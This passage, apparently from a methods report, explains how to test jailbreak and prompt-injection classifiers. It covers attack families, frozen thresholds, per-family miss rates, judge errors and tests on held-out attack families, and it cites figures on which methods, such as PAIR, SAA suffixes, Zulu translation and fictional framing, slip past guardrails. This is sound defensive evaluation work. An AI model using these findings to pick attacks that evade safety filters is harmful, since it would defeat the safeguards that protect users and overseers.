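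An attack with two labels counts under both, so adding up the misses for each label counts some of them twice. The rates also depend on how often the tester ran each family. In BLINDSPOT, two families that plant instructions in material the agent reads had 176 runs each, and one that invents social proof had 162, while more specialized families had fewer. The numbers differ because Asif and colleagues ran an attack only where it could work, and left other pairings out of the denominator so that they wouldn't count as successful defenses. For example, an attack that reuses an expired approval makes no sense in a scenario without approvals. Excluding these pairings is right, but a pooled rate then gives extra weight to attacks that fit many scenarios, which may not be the ones attackers would choose. If each family has its own rate, unequal numbers of runs only make some rates less precise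 than others.

For a classifier test, it seems best to give each combination its own family and label it with every method it contains. Nobody can test every combination, so a tester could start with those that people have already tried and with pairs of methods that each have a high miss rate, then add a random sample of the rest.

### Checking that each attack works

An attack belongs in the test only if it gets harmful help from the model when the classifier is off. Similarly, FIDO's laboratories must first check that a spoof can work. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* invalidates any spoof that can't pass as the real person without spoof detection, along with all the tests that used it.

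Failed attacks can raise or lower a classifier's results. Suppose a family has 200 prompts. With the classifier off, 50 get harmful help and the other 150 get refusals or nonsense. The classifier flags 20 of the 50 working attacks and 15 of the 150 failed ones.

| What the tester counts | Misses | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unflagged prompts, among working attacks | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Unflagged prompts, among all attacks | 165 of 200 | 82.5% |
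| Harmful answers, among all attacks | 30 of 200 | 15% |

The second count makes the classifier look worse than it is, because prompts that passed but did no harm count as misses. The third makes it look much better than it is, because the classifier gets credit for the model's refusals and the attacker's mistakes. The second count could also make the classifier look better than it is. If the failed attacks were obvious gibberish and the classifier flagged all 150, the miss rate would again be 15%.

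In JailbreakRadar, Prompt Guard let through 98% of the Zulu prompts, but only 29% of the Zulu attacks succeeded. Without the filter, 30% succeeded, so it had almost no effect.

Disguising a request can make a model less likely to give an unsafe answer. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent eight open models 264 plain requests, then disguised versions of the same requests. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 19% overall, but three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised versions. Those models may have failed to interpret the disguised requests, or detected the style of a jailbreak and refused regardless of the content.

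Attacks also fail in different ways. According to *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), PAIR attacks mostly ended in refusals, while those from another method, ReNeLLM, mostly produced unhelpful answers. A check that detects only refusals would therefore remove many of the failed PAIR attacks and keep many of the failed ReNeLLM ones.

Chu and colleagues' grading method is stricter. A language model checks whether each response does more than reword the request, answers it as the attacker wants, and contains any of what the attacker asked for. An attack counts as successful only if the response meets all three criteria. This method agreed with human graders on about 95% of 640 responses, compared with 76% for searching for set phrases. The grader may still fail on some families. The MLCommons benchmark left one of its 12 attacks out of the results because its automated evaluation couldn't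 handle it. Omitting a result is better than publishing an unreliable one.

The underlying request also needs checking, because a classifier that passes an allowed question has made no mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examined the ten "political activities" questions in JailbreakRadar and judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

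Whether an attack works also depends on the model. With no filter, Base64 attacks succeeded 49% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Llama 3. A more capable model may understand a cipher that its predecessor couldn't, so testers should keep the discarded prompts and repeat the check whenever the guarded model changes. Developers who have a version of the model without refusal training could also run the check on that version to distinguish attacks the model refuses from attacks it can't understand.

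Because models answer somewhat randomly, testers should try each prompt several times before discarding it, and should report how many prompts they discarded from each family. If a family has no prompts left, they should report "no working attacks" rather than a miss rate of 0%, which would suggest that the classifier had stopped something.

### Do families have real boundaries?

One could object that this sorting is arbitrary, because any jailbreak can be combined with any other and researchers draw the lines in different places. Chu and colleagues put GCG and PAIR in one class because both use feedback to improve a prompt. Wang and colleagues' survey classifies GCG as an optimization-based attack, while PAIR fits its definition of a generation-based one. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks could also be grouped in other ways, such as by the access they need.

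A grouping can be useful even though the objection is right that no grouping is the true one, because methods do behave differently in practice. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, two automated attacks each made 300 attempts against the same guard, aiming at the same harmful behaviors. In 55 cases only the attack driven by a language model got through, in 6 only the genetic search did, and in 3 both did. The numbers are small and the two attacks had different budgets, but results from one would have been a poor guide to the other.

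A fixed, published rule for grouping attacks stops testers from redrawing the families after they see the results. It also lets a second laboratory sort the same prompts the same way, and it makes this year's figures comparable with last year's. It can't show that the list of families is complete or that the next attack will resemble any of them, and a developer can still choose a rule that makes its classifier look good.

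The best protection against a grouping rule that makes a classifier look better than it is is to sort the same prompts a second way and see which conclusions still hold. JailbreakRadar has enough data to try this. Under the paper's own classes, Prompt Guard's results on fine-tuning-based attacks look middling. JailbreakRadar also notes which methods use or start from existing jailbreak prompts. Prompt Guard missed at most 1% of the prompts from each of those seven methods, and between 20% and 100% from each of the other nine. The middling result therefore came from the grouping. The finding that Prompt Guard misses most AdvPrompter attacks holds under both groupings.

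In BLINDSPOT, Asif and colleagues similarly sorted their 22 families into five groups by the main way each attack causes a failure. Attacks that chain several tools together had the highest success rate against all 13 models, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same from group to group. GPT-4o's failure rate ranged from 18% to 28% across the five groups, but each group can average several families, so a single family could succeed far more than 28% of the time.

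## Setting the threshold and counting misses in each family

Once testers have settled the list of families and checked that the attacks work, they need to choose a threshold, which affects every family's miss rate. They should choose it using only legitimate traffic. If they look at the attack results first, they can adjust the threshold until the classifier just catches a difficult family.

### The order of the steps

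The tester collects legitimate traffic, splits it in two and picks a maximum false-alarm rate, such as 1%. If the first part has 1,000 prompts, a threshold between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores flags exactly ten of them, or 1%. The tester then freezes the threshold and measures the false-alarm rate on the second part, which played no role in choosing it. Finally, the tester runs the classifier on every attack family at the same threshold and reports each family's miss rate beside the measured false-alarm rate.

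*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors in roughly this way on 12 attack families. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's path through the guarded model's layers with the paths of stored harmless and harmful prompts. The table gives some of MTK's results with a 5% budget, set on messages real users sent to a chatbot.

| Family | Method | Missed on Llama 3 | Missed on Mistral |
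| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAA | Template plus a suffix found by search | 99.8% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Templates evolved by a program | 4% | 89% |
| DrAttack | Request split into pieces | 14% | 88% |
| Zulu | Translation | 25% | 31% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a second language model | 17% | 9% |
| Average of all 12 families | | 26% | 39% |
| Measured false alarms | | 3.2% | 4.8% |

Which attack families MTK misses most depends heavily on the model it guards, so a report should give the guarded model's name and the false-alarm rate with each miss rate.

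A 5% budget is also generous, given that Anthropic's cascade refused only 0.05% of real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues tightened the budget to 1%, MTK's average miss rate on Llama 3 rose from 26% to 83%. At that budget, no detector that reads the model's internals had an average miss rate below 58% on any of the four models they tested.

### Why every family needs the same threshold

Suppose a classifier scores prompts from 0 to 100 and gives these results:

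| Threshold | False alarms | Role-play missed | Ciphers missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 0.5% | 4% | 70% |
| 60 | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| 40 | 8% | 1% | 5% |

A tester who wants miss rates of at most 5% in every family could set the threshold at 80 for role-play and 40 for ciphers. The report would then show miss rates of 4% and 5%, with false alarms averaging about 4%. No deployed system could match these rates, because it doesn't know which family a prompt belongs to, or whether the prompt is an attack at all. It would miss 70% of ciphers with the threshold at 80 and flag 8% of legitimate requests with the threshold at 40. Using both thresholds at once doesn't help, because every prompt that scores above 80 also scores above 40.

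Miss rates on real data can be even more sensitive to the threshold. With Llama 2 as the guarded model, MTK missed 89% of SAA prompts when it flagged 5.4% of legitimate traffic and none when it flagged 7.6%. Nearly all the SAA prompts scored just under the first threshold. A tester could eliminate these misses by lowering the threshold slightly for SAA alone, and a reader who saw only the final table couldn't tell.

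The same thing can happen less deliberately when each attack dataset comes with its own harmless prompts and the tester resets the threshold for each dataset. If the harmless prompts are homework questions in one dataset and computer security questions in another, a 1% false-alarm rate may require a low threshold on the first and a high one on the second, in which case the two results describe systems with different thresholds.

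*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial product, makes better use of separate thresholds by treating them as a diagnostic. It applies one threshold with a 1% false-alarm target to every dataset and reports all results at that threshold. It then calculates the threshold each source would have needed to reach the same target. A wide spread among these thresholds means that the shared one suits some sources badly.

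A deployed system can use different thresholds if it can select the right one from the prompt alone. For example, it could detect the language and apply a stricter threshold to Zulu prompts. But then the language detector is part of the classifier, and the tester has to count its mistakes in the results, along with the false alarms on ordinary Zulu speakers' prompts.

Detection rates can change even with a frozen threshold if something else changes the scores. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew MTK's stored examples at random. On Mistral, its detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. On Llama 3, deliberately adding SAA-like examples raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other 11 families from about 79% to 73%. A developer who changes the detector to catch one family therefore has to retest all of them.

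An update to the guarded model can have a similar effect on a probe that reads its activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a direct check in which the tester runs the same legitimate prompts before and after the update, with the threshold unchanged, and compares the false-alarm rates. The tester should also compare detection rates.

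### Which legitimate traffic to use

The prompts used to set the threshold should resemble those the service will receive. Tehabsim and colleagues first set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions written for training chatbots, again aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. MTK then flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' messages, depending on which model it was guarding.

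The mistake also made the detector look much better at stopping attacks. With Llama 2 and the Dolly threshold, MTK missed an average of 3.5% of attacks per family. With a threshold set on real users' messages, it missed 43%. A tester who used only Dolly would have reported a 3.5% miss rate and a false-alarm rate of about 5%, when the false-alarm rate on real messages was 24%.

A threshold can raise more false alarms on new traffic than on the traffic used to set it, even when both come from similar sources. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that works by comparing texts. Its threshold raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, but when the tasks and source formats changed, the guardrail flagged 8% of one model's legitimate replies and 36% of the other's. The threshold was also high enough to cut detections for the first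 model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. The reported false-alarm rate should therefore come from fresh traffic, preferably from a different week or group of users than the traffic used to set the threshold.

Real traffic includes some attacks. If the tester leaves them in, correct flags count as false positives and the threshold ends up too high. Removing everything that looks suspicious makes the threshold too low, because harmless but sensitive questions are removed too. People need to read at least the highest-scoring prompts, because those determine the threshold.

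Harmless questions on sensitive subjects also need a separate test. Suppose biology questions make up 1% of a service's harmless traffic, and the classifier flags 40% of them but only 0.1% of everything else. The overall false-alarm rate is about 0.5%, which sounds tolerable even though the service would be nearly useless to a biology student. The tester should run a set of these questions at the frozen threshold and report the results by subject. For a biology classifier, the set might include questions about vaccines, food poisoning and laboratory safety.

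*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) reports how five production classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) handle prompts of this kind. The audit started from 150 harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of safe requests that are easily mistaken for harmful ones. It assumed that a harmless prompt stays harmless when reworded. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the reworded prompts.

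Punjabi then recalibrated the classifiers with a method that uses paraphrases to set a threshold for each prompt. False alarms fell to 11–23%, but so did detection of harmful prompts from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The five classifiers had detected 36–100% of these prompts before recalibration. Afterward, four detected 10–14% and Llama Guard 4 detected 42%. This suggests that much of the original detection came from flagging anything that looked sensitive.

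The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the 92% is not an estimate of how much ordinary traffic a classifier would flag. The recalibrated thresholds vary from prompt to prompt, so the later figures aren't what a single frozen threshold would give. Still, the main finding is that a default threshold doesn't reliably limit false alarms, which is a good reason for testers to measure the false alarm rate themselves.

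Easy prompts can instead make false alarms look rare. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts written by ChatGPT-5, such as a request for a short email asking a professor for an extension. Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1% of them, but in Punjabi's audit it flagged at least 5%. Both figures are correct, but a report that gave only the first would give a chemistry teacher little idea of how often the classifier would flag their questions.

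### Attempts, goals and conversations

A miss rate also depends on whether the tester counts attempts or goals. An attempt is one prompt sent to the system. A goal is one harmful request, which an attacker may try many times in different wordings. Most published attack success rates count goals, and a goal often counts as a success if any attempt at it works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that anyone can raise such a rate by sampling more answers.

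Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and the classifier misses 50 of the 1,000 attempts. The miss rate per attempt is 5%, but the share of goals with at least one miss depends on how the 50 misses are spread across the goals.

| Where the misses fall | Attempts missed | Goals with at least one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten attempts at 5 goals | 5% | 5% |
| At random (expected result) | 5% | 40% |
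| One attempt at each of 50 goals | 5% | 50% |

The middle row assumes independent attempts. If p is the chance that one attempt gets through, the general formula is

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 10, this is about 40%.

Attempts are rarely independent, however. Some goals are easier to disguise than others, and attempts at the same goal often share wording. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) addresses the first problem by letting p vary between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If p averages 1% but most goals are nearly impossible and a few are easy (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9), the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a goal succeeds is about 22%, compared with 63% under the simple formula.

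Resending a blocked prompt rarely works against a classifier that scores prompts, but it can work against one that scores answers. The model samples a new answer each time, so the same prompt can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth.

Stopping rules cause another distortion. Automated attacks usually stop once they succeed, so difficult goals contribute more attempts than easy ones. If an attack succeeds on the first attempt at one goal and fails 50 times at another, its success rate is 2% per attempt and 50% per goal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts alone reversed the ranking of two attacks. It recommends publishing records of individual attempts and results for several attempt budgets. For a classifier, the miss rate per attempt and the share of goals with a miss within 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be enough for most purposes.

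For attacks that span several messages, the report should count misses by conversation, because the messages aren't separate attempts. When an attack builds up gradually, a flag on any message can end it. Suppose a tester runs 50 conversations of six messages each, and the classifier flags only the last message in 40 of them. It has passed 260 of 300 messages, or 87%, but missed only 10 of 50 conversations, or 20%. The 20% is the useful figure, since the early messages may have been harmless by themselves. The report should also show which message was flagged in each conversation, because a flag on the last message comes too late if the model has already given the dangerous part of its answer.

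### Filters in layers

Chang and colleagues built GuardrailAgent, which has one filter for prompts and another for answers. To test the answer filter, they selected jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, a small and weakly protected model. They then measured the input miss rate (the share of these jailbreaks that got past the prompt filter) and the output detection rate (the share of those missed jailbreaks that the answer filter caught).

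| System | Input miss rate | Output detection rate | Missed by both filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 54.5% |

The last column follows from the other two:

missed by both = input miss rate × (1 − output detection rate)

For GuardrailAgent, that is 0.137 × 0.841 = 0.115. Its second filter therefore adds little, bringing misses down by about two percentage points.

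Testers can't predict the combined result of two filters from separate tests of each. AutoDefense, which only checks answers, caught 47.3% of the same jailbreaks, but those included easy ones that GuardrailAgent's input filter would already have stopped. AutoDefense might catch far fewer of the rest, so the two filters together could miss more than the roughly 7% found by multiplying their separate miss rates (0.137 × 0.527).

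A prompt can get past the input filter without leading to a harmful answer. Of the full set of 1,440 prompts, which includes attacks that don't work on the model, 6.9% got past GuardrailAgent's input filter and 4.9% led to a harmful answer. The filter's miss rate rises from 6.9% to 13.7% if the tester counts only the confirmed jailbreaks.

Together, the two filters missed about 6% of the full set, but they missed 24% of PAIR attacks, 22% of attacks from TAP, a related method, and none from AutoDAN. For each family, a tester could sort every attempt into one of five groups: flagged at the prompt, flagged at the answer, refused by the model, answered harmlessly, or answered harmfully. Readers could then calculate whichever rate they need from the five shares, which add up to 100%.

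False alarms also accumulate across layers. If two filters each flag 1% of legitimate requests, the system flags between 1% and 2%, depending on how much the flagged requests overlap. Reports of a layered system's miss rates must therefore include its combined false-alarm rate. Chang and colleagues ran the rival systems at their default settings. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of the easy harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. Some of GuardrailAgent's advantage may come from flagging prompts more readily.

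### When the judge is wrong

Testers usually rely on an automated judge to decide which attacks work with the classifier off and which answers are harmful with it on. The choice of judge can affect the results more than anything else in the test. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) kept the judging instructions the same and changed only the language model that applied them. The reported success rate of one attack, I-GCG, ranged from 6% to 88%.

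In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 596 answers. The HarmBench classifier, which was trained specifically for judging, caught 97% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it called harmful were harmful. The other three judges were small general-purpose models given short instructions. They were right 81–94% of the time when they called an answer harmful, but they caught only 6–65% of the harmful answers. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer changed their verdict in 39–88% of cases. Gao didn't tune the instructions, so better wording might have helped.

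Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. This can work for an overall figure but not for separate families, because precision depends on the share of answers in a family that are harmful. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless answers. In a family where half the answers are harmful, the reported success rate would be 57%, and multiplying it by the classifier's precision of 0.835 gives 47%, which is close to the truth. In a family where no answers are harmful, the reported rate would be 16%, and the correction would reduce it only to 13%.

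A better correction uses the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, s, and the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, f:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

This gives 50% and 0% in the two cases. But it assumes that s and f are the same in every family, and they often aren't.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models grade the same 900 answers, 100 from each of nine attack families. The share they marked as giving the harmful help ranged from 1% to 24.8%. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, counted 26 answers to prompts with a fictional framing as harmful, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, agreed on only 2 of them. For prompts that begin with examples of a model complying, the reference judge counted 10, and Qwen3-8B agreed on 8. The fictional framing therefore looks like the more successful method to one judge and possibly the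 less successful to the other. (Qwen3-8B also marked 11 other answers as harmful, which could change its order.)

The likely reason is that the grading instructions had a category for evasive answers, which included retreating into fiction. The small models seem to have put harmful answers in that category because they looked like stories. If Qwen3-8B had screened for working attacks, it would have thrown out 24 of the 26 fiction-based ones, leaving only two to test the classifier on.

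High overall agreement doesn't rule this out. On another set of 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time while marking none as harmful, because most were plain refusals. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many answers each judge put in each category, which would have exposed the problem.

Judge errors also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent. After 500 failed attempts at a goal, there is a 92% chance that it has marked at least one as a success. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found signs of this in Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision.

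Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for answers that one automated judge had classified as harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than guessing. This result probably understates their general accuracy, because the sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had recognized as harmless. But it suggests that judges are unreliable on answers that another judge has wrongly classified as harmful, and automated attacks produce many of those.

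Davis and colleagues reduced the disagreement between judges by changing the task. A language model reads only the answer and infers what request it would satisfy, then a second step checks whether the inferred request matches the original better than several decoys do. The gap between judges for I-GCG shrank from 82 percentage points to 12. The method misses some real successes, particularly when the answer is incomplete, so a tester who used it to screen attacks would discard some that work.

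For a report by family, people should label a random sample of answers from each family, including answers the judge marked harmless. If the judge does much worse on one family than on the others, the tester can estimate s and f separately for that family or have people grade all of its answers. A sample of 20 labels is too small to distinguish a judge that catches 80% of harmful answers from one that catches 95%.

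## Measuring performance on attack families the classifier has not seen

A miss rate for a known family shows how well a classifier stops attacks that its developer prepared for. Attackers can also use methods the developer has never seen, which testers can't collect in advance. Testers usually withhold some existing attacks from the training data instead and measure how many get past the classifier. How much this reveals depends on how different the withheld attacks are from the training attacks.

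### Degrees of novelty

An attack can be new to a classifier in several ways, and people call all of them "unseen".

| What is new | Example | What a low miss rate suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompts | A role-play template from the training data, filled with new harmful requests | The classifier recognizes the template whatever the request |
| The variant | The same template with a new character and reworded instructions | It doesn't depend on exact wording |
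| The family | Base64, when the training data had no encoded text | It can stop at least one method it never trained on |
| The family and the legitimate text | Base64, tested alongside harmless computer code, when the training data had neither | It can do so without flagging everything unfamiliar |

New prompts and new variants still belong to a known family.

The most common test is to hold out a random sample of prompts. At best, this measures performance on new prompts from known families, and sometimes the held-out prompts are nearly identical to the rest. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the published prompts for SAA, an attack that adds a suffix to a template, all share the same underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix, so a random split would put near copies on both sides. They built a more varied set by combining the template and suffixes with 850 different requests.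 They also ran those requests without the suffix as a control, to show how much detection depends on it. But the new set still tests a known family if the detector has SAA examples to compare against.

### Leaving out one family at a time

To test novel families, a developer can train the classifier repeatedly, leaving out a different family each time. The procedure, called leave-one-family-out, has eight steps:

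1. Take the frozen list of families and delete duplicates, including near copies that appear in two datasets.
2. Pick one family. Remove its prompts from all the development data, along with close variants and any combined attacks that use its method.
3. Set aside some harmful requests and use only those in the test. Otherwise the classifier may recognize a request from another family's prompts.
4. Set aside at least one source of legitimate text, preferably one that looks like the withheld family.
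5. Train the classifier on what remains. Use the same remaining data for every other design choice, such as when to stop training or which layer of the model a probe reads.
6. Set the threshold on legitimate traffic from the remaining sources, then freeze it.
7. Run the classifier on the withheld attacks and the withheld legitimate text, and record the miss rate and false-alarm rate.
8. Put everything back, pick the next family and start again with an untrained classifier.

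In step 6, the withheld legitimate text, like the withheld attacks, must not be used to set the threshold. Otherwise, the false-alarm rate on that text will automatically be close to the target, and the test won't measure false alarms for unfamiliar users.

Examples of a held-out family can also reach a classifier in ways that people don't think of as training. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which tests detectors of attacks on AI agents, withholds each of seven attack families from both the training data and the demonstrations given to language models acting as detectors. The family should also be withheld from a detector's stored examples and from any hand-written rules, such as one that decodes Base64 text before the classifier reads it.

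A good result from a single run may also be due to chance. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) withholds each of ten attack sources in turn and repeats each test with five random seeds, for 50 runs. Some of its prompt streams switch from a known source to the withheld one, and others switch between two known sources. The known-to-known streams are a good control for any system meant to detect novelty, because a monitor that reacts to every change would raise an alarm on both kinds.

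Each round of the procedure produces a different classifier, and the developer usually ships another one, trained on every available family. The withheld-family miss rate therefore estimates how the developer's method would have done against that family before anyone knew about it. It is best reported beside the ordinary miss rate for the same family, because the difference shows how much the classifier gained from training on examples of that family.

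### Leaving out whole datasets

Many collections of attacks have no family labels, but a tester can still leave out one dataset at a time. *When Benchmarks Lie* did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The study merged two datasets built around the same password game, so there were 17 rounds.

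The main classifier was a logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The study measured its performance with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate prompt. An AUC of 1 means every attack scores higher than every legitimate prompt, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The classifier's AUC was 0.996 with an ordinary random split and 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn, a drop of 8.4 percentage points. It ranked 0.4% of positive-negative pairs wrongly in the first test and 8.8% in the second, about 22 times as many. The drop was 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B, though all three had an AUC of at least 0.998 with the random split.

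Part of the drop may be an artifact of pooling. The 17 rounds produce 17 classifiers, and the pooled AUC compares scores across them, so it can fall if the scores are on different scales. The accuracy for each dataset doesn't have this problem because it comes from one classifier. Six of the datasets had official test sets, which allowed a comparison between classifiers trained on other samples from the same dataset and classifiers that weren't.

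| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with related training samples | Accuracy without | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
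| SafeGuard | Manipulated contexts and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples, so the gaps are approximate. They still vary too much to correct an ordinary test result by subtracting a standard amount. Detection also depends on the guarded model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the prompt injections in InjecAgent, a withheld dataset, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

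### The shortcuts

A classifier can do well on familiar datasets by learning what each one looks like. Six of the datasets in the study contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so recognizing one of these datasets was enough to label a prompt correctly. For instance, a classifier could learn that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless. A separate classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

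To look for such shortcuts, the study broke the model's activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool whose features ideally each correspond to one concept. It took the 50 features with the largest weights in the classifier and measured how much weight each kept when a dataset was missing from training. If w is a feature's usual weight and w₋ᵢ is its weight without dataset i, then

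retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets

A feature with a retention near 1 works much the same whichever dataset is missing. The study counted features below 0.5 as shortcuts and found 14 among the 50 (28%). One shortcut that seemed good at separating attacks from harmless prompts kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was missing. On Gemma-3-27B, 44% of the top features were shortcuts.

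The 28% figure depends on the cutoff, and would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. It also isn't clear that these features cause the drop in performance. Removing all 14 changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points because other features carried much the same information. The study also tested seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets and removing the activation directions that best identify them. The best remedy raised accuracy by 0.7 points and the worst lowered it by 1.75. The drop is well established, but developers can't yet assume that a standard technique will fix it.

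Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points in the five datasets with a more even mix of attacks and harmless text, so shortcuts from all-attack and all-harmless datasets can't fully explain the drop.

### A dataset is not a family

Leaving one dataset out of training may not make its attacks new to the classifier, because another dataset can contain the same kind. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist mainly of plain harmful requests. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that the classifier caught about 71% of their prompts when each dataset was left out separately, but about 45% when both were left out together. For two jailbreak datasets, leaving out both instead of one changed the result by only one percentage point, possibly because the two had little in common.

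Conversely, one dataset may be a poor sample of its family. At the default threshold, the classifier missed 9% of AdvBench and 57% of HarmBench when each was withheld. A tester who had only AdvBench would have concluded that the classifier detects unfamiliar harmful requests well.

It is therefore better to withhold every dataset that contains a given family and report the results for each dataset separately. A developer whose data lacks family labels can still improve on a random split by leaving out one dataset at a time. Each round of training took only minutes for this small classifier, but repeated training could take too much compute for a large one.

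### Why the legitimate text has to be new as well

Suppose a developer withholds a family of attacks from training but takes the legitimate text for both training and testing from the same few collections. Classifier A has learned some general signs of an attack, while classifier B has learned to recognize those collections and flags everything else.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
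| Withheld attacks missed | 20% | 0% |
| False alarms on familiar kinds of legitimate text | 1% | 1% |
| False alarms on new kinds of legitimate text | 2% | 90% |

B catches every attack in the novel family, but it can't distinguish a new attack from a new kind of user. A tester who measures only the first two rows would miss this and could conclude that B generalizes and is the better classifier. If the developer raised the threshold to reduce B's false alarms, the withheld attacks would start getting through.

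The Enron result is a milder version of this. The classifier flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it had trained on others from the collection, but 17.4% when it hadn't, although the emails were no more suspicious. A tester who split the collection between training and testing would have understated the false alarm rate on unfamiliar email by a factor of about 20.

*LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case from the latest round of a contest for detectors of fake fingerprints. One entry judged photos of fingers taken with phones and was right at least 95% of the time on three phone models. On a fourth model, which was missing from its training data, accuracy fell to 56%. About 53% of that phone's images were fakes, so flagging every image as fake would have been almost as accurate.

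In the study of attacks on AI agents, the tester withholds both the attacks and legitimate sessions that ran on the same host computers. A jailbreak tester should similarly withhold harmless text that resembles the withheld attacks. For Base64 attacks, this means harmless encoded data and computer code. For attacks translated into Zulu, it means ordinary Zulu messages, and for role-play attacks, requests for help with a novel. A classifier that flags the attacks and passes their harmless counterparts has probably learned something about attacks.

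### Guardrails on new prompts

Finished products often do much worse in tests on unfamiliar prompts, but it can be hard to tell whether novelty is the reason. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it was right on 91.0% of the published prompts and only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 percentage points.

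These accuracies cover both attacks and harmless prompts, and the study's totals imply that about 500 of the published prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. That difference raises the accuracy on the published set of a guardrail that lets most prompts through, but it can't explain the drop. Even under the assumptions that make the drop smallest, Qwen3Guard caught at least 85% of the published attacks and at most 36% of the new ones.

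Young suggests the cause may be contamination, meaning that the guardrails' training data included test prompts or close copies of them. That is plausible for collections that anyone can download. But the new prompts also differed in style. Many presented a harmful request as academic research or corporate security work, and even a guardrail trained on neither set might classify those less accurately. There were also few new prompts, so the accuracy on them is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

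A fairer test of contamination would keep the attack method fixed by using the published recipes to write new prompts. If the guardrail misses a much larger share of these than of the published prompts, it has probably memorized the published ones.

A small gap between performance on seen and unseen attack families isn't enough to recommend a guardrail, since one that misses half the attacks in every family has no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had an overall accuracy below 80%, and it sometimes generated harmful content instead of a classification.

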